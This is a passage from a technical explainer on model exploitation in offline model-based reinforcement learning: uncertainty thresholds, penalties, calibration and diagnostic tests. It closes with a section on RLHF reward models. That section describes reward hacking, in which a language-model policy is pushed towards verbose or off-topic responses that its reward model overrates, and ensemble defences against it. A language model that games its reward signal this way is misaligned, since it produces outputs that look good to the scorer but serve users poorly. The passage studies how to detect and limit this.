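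This failure comes from the value network and can occur even if the model is perfect. It looks like model exploitation because the policy's predicted return is high but its actual return is low.

### The test with a perfect model

Sims and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned model with the physics simulator and keeping the rest of the procedure, including the short rollouts. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so any uncertainty penalty is zero. MOPO, MOBILE and similar methods then become the same algorithm, so one set of runs can represent them all.

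The table compares MOBILE with RAVL, the remedy Sims and colleagues propose. Each score is an average over six runs. "Medium-expert" data come from both a medium-quality policy and an expert.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, perfect model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
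| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

MOBILE's average score fell from 96.7 to 38.5 with a perfect model. It scored below 20 on five of the nine datasets, including Hopper medium-expert, where its score fell from 112.6 to 6.1, but two of the three HalfCheetah scores barely changed.

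In practice, a designer with a perfect model would use longer rollouts. Cutting rollouts short in such a model is still a good test of the explanation, because model error cannot cause any failure that results. The test also suggests that a method that works because of its uncertainty penalties may get worse as the model improves and the penalties shrink. When Sims and colleagues blended the learned model's predictions with the simulator's on Walker2d medium-expert data, MOPO failed as the blend became more accurate, even though they retuned λ for these experiments.

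They extend the conclusion to MOReL, whose halt state also has no effect when the models never disagree. This goes beyond the evidence, because MOReL uses rollouts of up to 500 steps and a different optimiser.

The rewards in the learned models are a second piece of evidence. Without a penalty, value estimates on the benchmark grew past 10¹⁰, which would require rewards of around 10⁸ per step at γ = 0.99. Sims and colleagues found that the policy's rewards in the model averaged 4.89 on HalfCheetah, 2.37 on Hopper and 3.96 on Walker2d, compared with 5.01, 2.44 and 3.96 under the true dynamics. The model's rewards were not excessive, so the inflation must have come from bootstrapping.

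### Repairing a few values in a toy world

To find out which values were wrong, Sims and colleagues built a world simple enough that they could calculate the true values. A point moves on a plane, and its next position is its current position plus the action. Rollouts start inside a square and last 10 steps, while a real episode lasts 30. The algorithm trains on the true dynamics.

The policy improved for about 25 rounds. It then began to move toward states with untested values, and after about 160 rounds it was reaching edge-of-reach states. Its value estimates grew without limit and its performance collapsed. The final policy moved toward an arbitrary point at the edge, regardless of the rewards.

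Sims and colleagues then repeated the training but replaced the estimates at edge-of-reach states with the correct values. This affected only 0.4% of the states used in training, and it solved the problem completely. Since nothing else changed, the experiment is strong evidence that errors at those states caused the collapse in this world. The method cannot be used in practice, because a designer who knew the correct values would not need to learn them.

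### RAVL: a minimum over value networks

Instead of penalizing model uncertainty, RAVL (reach-aware value learning) bootstraps from the lowest estimate from several value networks, as An and colleagues did in EDAC, and it uses EDAC's term for keeping the networks diverse. EDAC trains on recorded steps, so its networks' estimates tend to differ wherever the new policy departs from the recorded actions, and taking the minimum discourages all such departures. RAVL trains mainly on rollouts in which the current policy chose the actions. Its networks are therefore trained on those actions in every state that a rollout passes through, and their estimates differ mostly for states that appear only at the end. Sims and colleagues confirmed in the toy world that the estimates differed much more at the edge.

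Ten networks were enough on every dataset except Hopper medium-expert, which needed thirty. With the perfect model, RAVL averaged 96.0 on the nine datasets in the table, about the same as its 93.8 with the learned model. Sims and colleagues retuned the strength of the diversity term for the perfect model, while MOBILE's corresponding setting, the penalty coefficient, no longer had an effect. Over all twelve datasets with learned models, RAVL averaged 77.3, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE and 76.0 for EDAC.

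RAVL performs this well without estimating the model's uncertainty. Sims and colleagues conclude that earlier penalties worked mainly by accident, because the model tends to be uncertain far from the data, which is also where edge-of-reach states tend to be. They found that MOPO's penalty correlated with disagreement among RAVL's value networks at 0.49 on Hopper, 0.43 on Walker2d and 0.27 on HalfCheetah. The two measures overlap somewhat, but even the highest correlation leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained. On a benchmark where the policy sees only images, adding an uncertainty penalty improved RAVL's performance, so the penalty probably did more there than correct the values of edge-of-reach states.

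Sims and colleagues also warn that models of the main benchmark robots are unusually accurate. The edge-of-reach problem therefore dominates there, but on other tasks it could be mixed with real model error. RAVL offers little protection against that error. If the delivery robot's rollouts can follow the badly overrated route B from start to finish, all the value networks train on the same imagined steps and learn that B is worth about 20. Their minimum is then also about 20, so the robot takes B and earns nothing. Sims and colleagues therefore suggest combining RAVL with an uncertainty penalty where model errors matter.

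### Longer rollouts as a remedy

NEUBAY addresses the same problem with longer rollouts, so that discounting reduces the weight of the value network's estimate at the end. With γ = 0.99, that weight is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. A long rollout relies less on an untrained value estimate and more on predicted rewards, which helps only if the model stays accurate for that long.

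NEUBAY trains an agent with memory to do well on average over an ensemble of plausible models, without penalizing uncertainty. The agent can then work out during a real episode which model fits best, as a bandit example in the paper illustrates.

1. Train 128 models and keep the 100 that best predict held-out steps.
2. Calculate u for every recorded pair of state and action, as the standard deviation of the models' mean predictions. Set the threshold at the quantile ζ of these values. With ζ = 0.99, for example, 1% of recorded pairs exceed it, and with ζ = 1.0 none do.
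3. Start each rollout at a random point in a recorded episode, and give the agent the history up to that point.
4. Pick one model and, unlike MOPO, use it for the whole rollout.
5. Stop if u passes the threshold, the episode reaches its time limit or the robot reaches a real terminal state. Bootstrap in the first two cases.
6. Train the agent on a mixture of recorded and imagined steps, and repeat from step 3.

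Rollouts have no fixed cap, such as five or sixteen steps. With ζ = 1.0, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps in 21 of the 23 tasks whose episodes last up to 1,000 steps. The longest rollouts in those tasks ran for 256 to 1,000 steps.

Most learned models would fail over rollouts of this length. In a test on HalfCheetah, the states predicted by an ordinary ensemble grew explosively after about ten steps. NEUBAY prevents this with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each network to a standard size. This limits how far the predicted state can move in one step, so its distance from the starting state grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, though the prediction can still be wrong. Smaller ensembles also scored lower, with the D4RL locomotion average falling from 80.1 with 100 models to 71.6 with 20 and 65.9 with five.

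### Why a stricter cut made the agent overoptimistic

In the NEUBAY experiments, lowering the uncertainty threshold made the agent less cautious, contrary to what one would expect. The table gives average scores, leaving out the Adroit and AntMaze tasks on which the method always scored about zero. NeoRL uses much the same robots as D4RL but narrower data. In Adroit, a robot hand handles objects, and in AntMaze, a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze.

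| ζ | D4RL locomotion, 12 tasks | NeoRL locomotion, 9 tasks | Adroit, 3 tasks | AntMaze, 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.999 | 69.6 | 58.8 | 17.8 | 35.8 |
| 0.99 | 45.1 | 36.3 | 16.0 | 38.4 |
| 0.9 | 22.5 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 32.7 |

At ζ = 0.9, 10% of recorded pairs exceed the threshold. If imagined steps were no more uncertain than recorded ones, and each had an independent 10% chance of exceeding the threshold, a rollout would last ten steps on average. The value network's estimate would have a weight of about 0.9 in the target for the first state. At ζ = 0.99, the average would be 100 steps and the weight about 0.37. In practice, rollouts are probably shorter because the policy tends to move away from the data.

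A stricter cut therefore makes the agent rely more on value estimates at the edge, which no part of the algorithm is designed to lower. Scores were close to zero on 16 datasets at ζ = 0.9 and on six at 0.99. In those cases the agent's value estimates were much higher than the returns it earned, which fits this explanation better than excessive caution or lack of data.

The size of the effect is less certain, because the researchers tuned two other settings for each dataset at ζ = 1.0, using returns in the real environment, and did not retune them for the stricter thresholds. Some of the fall may come from that mismatch. But tuning alone can't easily explain both the inflated values and an average that drops with each stricter threshold, from 80.1 to 22.5.

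The result applies to an agent trained without a penalty. MOPO can use rollouts of one to five steps because its penalties lower the estimates near the edge, and RAVL can because taking a minimum also lowers them. Removing the penalty but keeping the short rollouts gives roughly the procedure that collapsed with the perfect model.

The treatment of the last step also explains why tightening the threshold has opposite effects in NEUBAY and MOReL. In MOReL, a stricter threshold sends more rollouts to the halt state, so the imagined return falls below the real one. In NEUBAY, it ends more rollouts with an untrained estimate, so the predicted value rises above the real one. Although the detector does the same job in both methods, moving a threshold from one to the other may reverse the direction of the error.

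### When longer rollouts hurt

By contrast, when Srinivasan and Knottenbelt varied MoMo's certainty threshold from 0.80 to 0.98 on six D4RL datasets, every loosening below 0.95 lowered performance, while tightening it to 0.98 made little difference. Longer rollouts help MoMo less because its penalty and policy constraint already keep value estimates low where rollouts are truncated. They are also riskier for it because it uses a single model and a certainty network that extrapolates poorly to new states.

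They attribute the decline to overestimated values that spread when rollouts stray too far from the data. At the other extreme, a threshold of 1 would be safe but pointless, because rollouts would have to reproduce recorded behaviour exactly and the model would add nothing new. The model does help at 0.95, where MoMo averaged 80.9 with rollouts and 73.1 without them.

However, short rollouts aren't always better when a method uses a penalty. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* describes another recent method, ADM-v2, which runs its model for the full 1,000 steps of an episode and subtracts an uncertainty penalty. Long rollouts helped ADM-v2 most when the penalty was strong, and very long ones could hurt when it was light. A plausible reason is that a long rollout gives the policy more opportunities to exploit the model, and only a strong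 penalty discourages this. ADM-v2's model, unlike MoMo's, is also designed to predict many steps ahead.

The best length therefore depends on whether the model or the value network is less reliable, and on what already restrains each. NEUBAY's long rollouts suit the locomotion tasks, where models are accurate. It averaged 28.8 across the six AntMaze tasks, compared with 64.9 for the best model-based method, because wall contacts and narrow data make those environments hard to model. Long rollouts also give the policy more time to find a blind spot, where a cut-off based on u doesn't stop it.

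### Truncation while the model itself is learning

Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, applied a cut-off earlier, while training the world model. They used about six million recorded steps from a simulation of ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. To train the model for long predictions, they fed its output back into it for up to 32 steps and compared each prediction with the recording. Early in training, the later predictions are mostly wrong, so they take computing time and provide a poor training signal.

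Their model has five output heads, whose disagreement serves as u. After a warm-up, prediction stops once the average disagreement reaches a threshold, but never before the fourth step. The threshold is the typical disagreement at the second prediction step, measured at the end of the warm-up. As disagreement falls, the rollouts lengthen without a hand-set schedule. In this setting, the algorithm doesn't have to estimate any future value at the last step, because it compares predictions with recorded states and leaves the missing predictions out of the loss.

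The table gives the prediction error in standard deviations of the data, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 |
| 8 steps after warm-up | 0.274 | 0.458 |
| Adaptive truncation | 0.288 | 0.389 |

Adaptive truncation gave the best long predictions, although training on fixed eight-step rollouts was better over 32 steps. Adaptive truncation also needed 72% fewer rollout steps to match the accuracy of the model that always trained on 32-step rollouts.

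The gain in accuracy came from starting with short rollouts and moving to longer ones. Zymla and colleagues recorded the rollout lengths from their adaptive runs and trained new models on the same schedule without using the uncertainty estimate u. The new models were just as accurate, to within the variation between runs, so the estimate was a convenient way to find a good schedule but was not essential to the gain.

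They then trained walking policies inside both models with a soft penalty, and saw no clear difference between those trained in the adaptive model and those trained in the fixed-horizon one. In both models, the imagined return exceeded the return in the physics simulator, and the gap shrank as λ increased. A 9% lower error over 160 steps may be too small to affect a policy. It is also an average over held-out recordings, so it is weak evidence of accuracy in the states that optimisation steers a policy towards.

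## Setting the threshold and testing what lies below it

Halt states and uncertainty cut-offs both need a threshold, the value of u above which the algorithm stops using the model's predictions. Offline, the designer has to derive this threshold from recorded data. But training applies it to imagined steps that the policy chose for their high predicted return, and on those steps the relationship between u and the model's error may be quite different.

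### Rules based on the recorded values of u

MOReL sets its threshold at the mean of u over the recorded steps plus β standard deviations, and NEUBAY uses a quantile. Other methods use the largest recorded value or a fraction of it. An invented dataset of 1,000 steps from the delivery robot shows how these rules differ. In it, u is 0.05 on 900 steps, 0.1 on 90, 0.3 on nine, and 2 on the one step where the robot skidded.

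| Rule | Threshold with the skid | Threshold without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean plus 5 standard deviations | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| 99th percentile | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Half the largest value | 1 | 0.15 |
| Largest value | 2 | 0.3 |

With the skid in the data, the threshold based on the largest value equals the u of the badly overrated route B, so B counts as known. The skid also doubles the threshold based on the mean, so route C, the near blind spot with a u of 0.2, counts as known too, but it doesn't change the threshold based on the percentile.

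*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* plots u over the recorded steps of its benchmark datasets and finds a long tail in most of them, though the skew varies. The same β therefore rejects a different share of steps in each dataset. One reviewer of the paper by Kidambi and colleagues called the rule ad hoc and warned that the choice could make the method unstable.

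A threshold set at a quantile of u rejects a fixed share of the recorded steps, whatever the scale of u and however accurate the model is. At the 99th percentile, it rejects 1% of the steps even if the model predicts all of them well. If the model predicts 5% of them badly, the threshold still accepts most of those.

The argument for using the largest value is that the data contain at least one real step with that much uncertainty, while anything higher is outside the range found in the data. This is the loosest of these rules, and a single odd recording can determine the threshold.

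The right threshold also depends on what the algorithm compares with it. *Uncertainty-driven Trajectory Truncation for Data Augmentation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) introduced TATU, which compares the threshold with the discounted sum of u since the start of the rollout. With a threshold of 0.15 and a u of 0.05 at every step, TATU stops at the fourth step, whereas a rule that checks each step separately would never stop. Copying a threshold from one method to the other can therefore greatly change the rollout length.

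Retraining the ensemble can also change the scale of u. Zymla and colleagues took the median disagreement over the last ten warm-up iterations, averaged it over at least three runs, and used the result as a fixed absolute threshold. This makes runs comparable, but only if the architecture and data stay the same.

### Calibrating on held-out errors

None of these rules uses the model's actual errors, although the designer can measure them on recorded steps kept out of training. One way to turn them into a threshold is conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution:

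1. On 199 held-out steps, divide the model's error by u.
2. Sort the ratios and take the 190th smallest, which is 95% of 200. Suppose it is 5.
3. If the robot can tolerate an error of 0.5 metres, set the threshold at 0.5/5 = 0.1.

For a new step, the error is then at most 5u with a probability of at least 95%. But this guarantee is an average over all steps, so the 5% of exceptions could all have a u below 0.1, where the threshold doesn't stop them.

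*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses this kind of quantile to decide when a fallback controller should take over from a robot that may spill a bottle. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) calibrates a threshold for unfamiliar transitions over whole trajectories and then applies it at each step, a useful precaution for long rollouts. A designer with 100 held-out episodes could take the largest u in each and set the threshold at the 96th smallest of those values, so that about 95% of similar episodes would finish without a false halt.

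Both guarantees require exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the held-out and new cases is equally likely. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) notes that predictions over time easily violate this, and instead adjusts the quantile as new outcomes arrive. Offline training can't use this adjustment because it produces no new outcomes. The violation is also worse there, because the policy changes in response to the threshold. Whoever controlled the robot generated the held-out steps, but the imagined steps come from a search for high predicted returns among everything the threshold admits.

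Calibration can be hard to achieve even on recorded data. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested the released ensemble of Li and colleagues' four-legged robot. After 100 predicted steps, the ensemble's spread ranked its errors very well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But only 4.6% of the errors were within one standard deviation, compared with 68% for a calibrated estimate. One cause was that the released code feeds the average prediction back to all five members at every step, so their disagreement doesn't build up as the error does. Letting each member continue from its own prediction raised the 4.6% to 33%.

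Singh then rescaled the spread separately for each prediction length, using nine recorded episodes to set the factors and the tenth to check them. This corrected the coverage at one standard deviation but not at two, so the estimate remained unreliable for the large errors that a threshold should exclude. The test covers one robot and one gait, with no policy training. Rescaling multiplies every u at a given prediction length by the same factor, so it cannot change which of two steps at that length looks safer.

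### What the theorem says about α

MOReL's Theorem 1 seems to offer a more principled way to choose the threshold, because it limits how far any policy's imagined return can exceed its real one. The limit includes a term proportional to α, the largest model error that the detector accepts. Another reviewer of Kidambi and colleagues' paper pointed out that α = 0 always seems to be the best choice under the theorem. At that setting the detector labels everything unknown and the method cannot work, so the reviewer asked what justifies a larger value.

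The theorem's lower bound on the imagined return includes a term for entering the unknown region. At α = 0, every policy halts at its first step and this term is largest. Raising α enlarges the known region, so the best policy stays inside it for longer and the term shrinks. The bound on the learned policy's shortfall is smallest at some intermediate α, but finding that value would require knowing when the best policy leaves the known region, which nobody knows before training.

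The numbers are also discouraging. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, returns lie between −100 and 100, a scale 200 wide. The α term is

2γα/(1−γ)² = 19,800α.

At α = 0.01, a model that is almost right everywhere may overstate the return by as much as 198, nearly the full range of possible returns. Lowering that limit to 10 requires an α of about 0.0005. The shortfall bound counts this term twice, so it still allows a shortfall of about 20 at that α.

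About half of the 198 comes from a simplification in the proof by Kidambi and colleagues. They replace 1 − (1−α)ᵗ, the probability that the real and simulated episodes have diverged by step t, with the larger but simpler αt. Without that replacement, the allowance at α = 0.01 is 99.5, but the α needed for an allowance of 10 is 0.00053, almost the same as before.

Few datasets could establish such accuracy. Even if a step has only two equally likely outcomes, estimating their probabilities with a standard error of 0.0005 takes a million recordings of that step. The working detector instead measures ensemble disagreement, which no formula converts into α.

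Zhang and colleagues derive a much smaller allowance for TATU, which they present as an improvement on MOReL's. It is the threshold on accumulated uncertainty multiplied by the sum of the largest reward, the penalty coefficient and the halt penalty. If the threshold is 0.01 and the other three values are each 1, the allowance is at most 0.03.

This bound fails in a simple case. Suppose the model is exact except at the first step, where, with probability 0.01, it sends the robot to a place worth 1 per step forever when the robot would really reach one worth −1 per step forever. The accumulated uncertainty never exceeds 0.01, so the rollout continues, and the model overstates the return by 0.01 × 198, or about 2. The allowance therefore has to include the effective horizon, which makes it about 198 times the threshold before any penalties. Limiting the overstatement to 10 then requires the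 discounted errors of a whole rollout to total at most 0.05.

### When u puts the options in the wrong order

Choosing the threshold well helps only if some threshold works. With the original numbers, any threshold between 0.1 and 0.2 worked, because it admitted the sound route A (u = 0.1) and stopped route C (u = 0.2). Suppose instead that the three models' predictions for C are closer together, at 14.95, 15 and 15.05. The mean is still 15 and the true return is still 0, but C's u falls to 0.05, below A's 0.1.

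| Threshold | Routes that halt | Choice | Predicted return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | B | 20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | B | C | 15 | 0 |
| 0.15 | B | C | 15 | 0 |
| 0.07 | A, B | C | 15 | 0 |
| 0.03 | A, B, C | D | 5 | 5 |

Every threshold that admits A now also admits C. Tightening the threshold from 0.15 to 0.07 excludes A, the sound route, but still admits C, the exploited one.

A soft penalty does no better, because C scores 15 − 0.05λ and A scores 10 − 0.1λ. C leads by 5 + 0.05λ, so raising λ widens the gap. A lower confidence bound has the same form, with β in place of λ. Taking the lowest of the three predictions also ranks C above A, at 14.95 to 9.9.

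The argument covers any rule that scores an option by its predicted return p and its uncertainty u, as long as a higher prediction never lowers the score S and a higher uncertainty never raises it. Then

S(15, 0.05) ≥ S(10, 0.05) ≥ S(10, 0.1),

so C scores at least as well as A. Halt states, penalties and confidence bounds all meet these conditions. Rewarding uncertainty would not help either, because B has the highest prediction and the highest u, so it would win.

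Only new information can put A ahead, such as a recording of someone driving route C, an ensemble member that predicts the ditch, or a different uncertainty estimate.

Even an informative u often puts steps in the wrong order. If u and the true error were jointly normal, the rank correlations that Lu and colleagues found for exploitative policies would mean that u misorders about 28% of pairs of steps on HalfCheetah and 20% on Hopper. Many of those pairs would have similar errors, so confusing them would do little harm. But optimisation favours pairs like A and C, in which the worse option also has the higher prediction.

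### What a hard threshold does achieve

Under a soft penalty, a large enough imagined reward can outweigh the penalty for uncertainty. A hard threshold prevents this. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that makes a policy more robust by planning against disturbed model predictions. The method stops rollouts where the variance between ensemble members passes a threshold. In the experiments, it performed worse without the cut-off than the policy it started from, which suggests that a hard limit matters. The paper rightly claims only that the cut-off prevents exploitation in areas where the ensemble members disagree.

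A threshold alone does not penalize errors below it. Suppose that at any u up to 0.1 the policy can find steps whose reward the model overstates by 10u. With a threshold of 0.1 and no other penalty, the policy can gain an imaginary reward of 1 at every step, or 100 over the effective horizon, without halting. A soft penalty with λ = 20 would make each of those steps a loss, which is a good reason to combine the two, as Fang and colleagues did. Neither the threshold nor the penalty helps with C, whose error is 300 times its u.

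### How well u picks out the worst errors

Lu and colleagues tested u as a detector of bad steps, which is how a threshold uses it. In imagined rollouts of their exploitative policies, they labelled the steps with the worst 10%, 5% or 1% of true errors as bad. They then checked how well each uncertainty measure separated these from the rest, without choosing a single threshold.

They used two standard scores, the area under the curve (AUC) and average precision. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad step has a higher u than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. Average precision comes from lowering the threshold from the top and recording, at each bad step, what share of the steps flagged so far are bad. It is the mean of those shares, and guessing gives roughly the share of bad steps in the data.

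The table gives the results for the ensemble standard deviation, averaged over the Hopper and HalfCheetah datasets. In the last two columns, "bad" means far from the nearest recorded state-action pair, whether or not the prediction was accurate.

| Steps labelled bad | Model error, AUC | Model error, average precision | Distance from data, AUC | Distance from data, average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
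| Worst 10% | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Worst 5% | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| Worst 1% | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

MOReL's own measure, the largest difference between two members, scored almost the same for the worst 1% of model errors, at 0.93 and 0.26.

Because bad steps are rare, an AUC of 0.93 still allows many false alarms. Among 10,000 steps with 100 bad ones, an average bad step would have about 690 ordinary steps ranked above it. The average precision of 0.25 reflects this better. A threshold that caught half of the bad steps at that precision would flag 200 steps, 150 of them outside the worst 1%, and would miss the other 50 bad steps. Still, 0.25 is about 25 times the precision of random guessing, and some of the 150 false alarms would be moderately large errors that are worth avoiding anyway.

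The detector was weaker at recognising steps far from the data. One known cause is feature collapse, in which a network maps very different inputs to nearly the same internal features, so a novel state gets a low u. Missing these steps isn't always harmful, because a useful model can generalise beyond its data. In one Hopper rollout, Lu and colleagues found that the model predicted some steps far from the data accurately and some steps close to it badly.

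These scores probably overstate how much a threshold protects against errors in training, because the policies were trained without one. The scores also give equal weight to errors of the same size, although a policy gains only from errors that raise its predicted return.

### Testing for exploitation below the threshold

A designer can look for this kind of exploitation after training by recording u at every imagined step the policy takes and comparing its distribution with that of held-out steps from the recorded data. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, the designer can compare the share of steps where u is between 0.09 and 0.1. If that share is 2% in the recorded data and 30% for the policy, the policy is favoring steps just below the threshold. A sharp cutoff at 0.1 is not itself evidence of exploitation, because the halt stops every rollout that crosses the threshold.

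Values of u can cluster just below the threshold for a harmless reason, since a good route through an area with little recorded data may happen to have a u of 0.095. Retraining with the threshold at 0.15 helps to check this. If the cluster moves up to just below 0.15, the policy is using whatever uncertainty the rule allows without penalty. If it stays near 0.095, the route itself is the more likely explanation.

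Crowding is still a prediction, because none of the experiments described above measured it directly. Lu and colleagues did not use a threshold in training, Kidambi and colleagues reported returns but not the distribution of u below the threshold, and Singh trained no policy. The closest evidence is the slow rise in disagreement that Guo and colleagues saw late in training, but they reported an average, and their method has no threshold either. A policy can also exploit the model without crowding. In the changed example, C has a u of 0.05, the most common value in the invented dataset, so a plot of u would show nothing unusual.

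Comparing predicted with real return can reveal exploitation that such a plot misses. The designer runs the policy from the same starting states in the model and in reality, or in a trusted simulator, and adds up the rewards in each. Using the value network's estimate instead would mix in the bootstrapping errors that Sims and colleagues found even with a perfect model. If an imagined rollout halts, the comparison should stop at that step. Otherwise, a halt penalty of 10 would offset an overstatement of 8 before the halt, and the model would look mildly pessimistic.

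A large gap shows that something is wrong but not where. To locate the errors, a designer can replay the imagined steps in the simulator, as Lu and colleagues did, and plot the errors against u. Large errors just below the threshold suggest that it is too loose, while large errors at ordinary values of u indicate a blind spot.

The replay has its own weakness, because the simulator accepted almost any state the model produced. Lu and colleagues had to clip extreme values, and they acknowledged that the real robot might be unable to reach some of the states. If it can't reach them, accurate predictions from those states don't show that the model is reliable.

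With a simulator, the designer can also retrain the policy with the true error in place of u, as Yu and colleagues did for MOPO. A much better result suggests that the uncertainty estimate is the weak part. If the result barely changes, the problem may be the optimiser, the form of the rule, or an error measure that predicts lost value poorly. Yu and colleagues could not run this test on two of their four tasks, because they could not use the recorded data to recover the true error from the simulator.

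Without a simulator, one can score the policy's imagined steps with a second uncertainty estimate that played no part in training. This estimate could come from the distance to the nearest recorded step or from a separately trained ensemble with a different architecture. Extra output heads on the existing network would be a poor choice. Singh points out that the five members of the four-legged robot's ensemble share most of their network, so they can disagree only about information that the shared part passes on.

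The two estimates have different scales, so each should be converted to a percentile of its values on held-out recorded steps. If the policy's steps are typically at the 60th percentile of the original u but the 99th of the second estimate, the policy has probably moved to places where the original estimate is too low, although the model may still be accurate there. If both are low and the real return is also poor, both estimates are missing the same model errors. The second estimate is informative only while it isn't used to optimise or choose policies, because selection would then favour policies whose model errors it also underestimates.

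Repeating these comparisons at several thresholds shows whether tuning can help. In the Hopper experiment by Kidambi and colleagues, the threshold with the best real return also removed the overstatement, so u seems to have identified the harmful errors well enough on that task. In the changed example, the predicted return stays at 15 and the true return at 0 for every threshold from 0.05 to just under 2, and below 0.05 the robot stands still. If the gap persists until the policy stops doing anything useful, u ranks the options wrongly, and the remedy is more data or a better u, for instance one refitted on the states the policy visits. If the gap grows as the threshold tightens, the likely cause is the value estimate at the cut, as in NEUBAY.

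The designer should also save the policy at intervals and test each version. If imagined and real return rise together while u rises, the model is probably generalising well. If imagined return keeps rising while real return falls, the policy is exploiting the model. In that case, a steady rise in u towards the threshold suggests that the policy is using the uncertainty the threshold allows, whereas a flat, low u suggests that u is missing the model's errors. Each version needs several training runs, because the gap between imagined and real return can be smaller than the variation between runs, as it was in Guo and colleagues' Hopper tests.

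## The same choice with reward models for language models

Training a language model needs no learned model of what happens next, because each word it chooses is simply added to the text. Developers instead learn the reward from data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a network called the reward model learns to give the preferred response the higher score. The language model, which is the policy, is trained to produce responses with high scores.

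*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, noting that the transitions are deterministic, so the uncertainty is in the reward. Errors can't build up through a chain of predicted states, but training can still push the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimisation. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives repetitive, overly verbose and stylistically exaggerated text as examples.

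Two common ways to optimise against a reward model are best-of-n sampling and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and returns the one with the highest score, which is a simple case of the optimizer's curse. PPO changes the policy in small steps, usually with a penalty on its KL divergence from the initial policy.

### A minimum or a variance penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, brought the choice between a worst case and a soft penalty into this setting. They train k reward models and combine their scores R₁ to R_k for each response in one of three ways:

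- mean optimisation: the mean of R₁ to R_k
- worst-case optimisation: the lowest of R₁ to R_k
- uncertainty-weighted optimisation: the mean of R₁ to R_k − λ × their variance

Using the lowest score from a set of reward models leaves no coefficient to tune, and it protects the policy as long as at least one model does not overrate the response. A made-up example with five reward models shows which overrated responses each rule catches.

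| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1.9, 2, 2, 2, 2.1 | 2 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Off-topic answer | 4, 4, 4, 4, −1 | 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Padded list | 3.4, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 0 |

Between the first two responses, the plain mean picks the off-topic answer and both cautious rules pick the correct one. When the padded list is added, all three rules pick it because, like route C, it has a high score and little disagreement.

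The variance penalty can also produce a lower score than the worst-case estimate. With λ above 1, the off-topic answer scores below −1, which is lower than its score from any of the five models. Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules by applying the earlier formula, for an adversary that is penalized for distorting the model, to the distribution of rewards. If the rewards are normally distributed, λ is 1 divided by twice the weight on the adversary's penalty.

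Hahami and colleagues propose setting the coefficient that determines λ equal to the KL coefficient, so that λ needs no tuning. Coste and colleagues' usual KL coefficient of 0.01 would imply λ = 50, but they used 0.5 for best-of-n and 0.1 in one of their PPO comparisons. Hahami and colleagues accept that the two coefficients need not match, and suggest that a tuned λ may compensate for poorly calibrated variances. They also calculate that a variance estimated from five models has a relative error of about 71%, which a λ of 50 would magnify.

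Human comparisons determine only the difference between two scores, so a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt and fit the data equally well. This is a problem for the minimum across models, which may depend on one model alone if that model happens to score every response to a prompt three points lower than the others do. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

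### The test with a gold reward model

Measuring exploitation requires the true reward, and asking people to rate every response is expensive. Coste and colleagues adapted a design by Gao and colleagues in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human raters.

1. A policy with 1.4 billion parameters writes two responses to each of about 46,000 prompts.
2. The gold model, with 7 billion parameters, decides which response in each pair is better. For a second, noisy version of the dataset, the researchers flip 25% of these labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.
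3. Five much smaller reward models, most often with 44 million parameters each, learn from the labels.
4. The policy is optimised against the small models, and the gold model scores the results. A gold score that falls while the small models' score rises indicates overoptimisation.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than the average for a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. Using the minimum or the variance penalty did not lead to overoptimisation. Using the plain mean did, but only with noisy labels.

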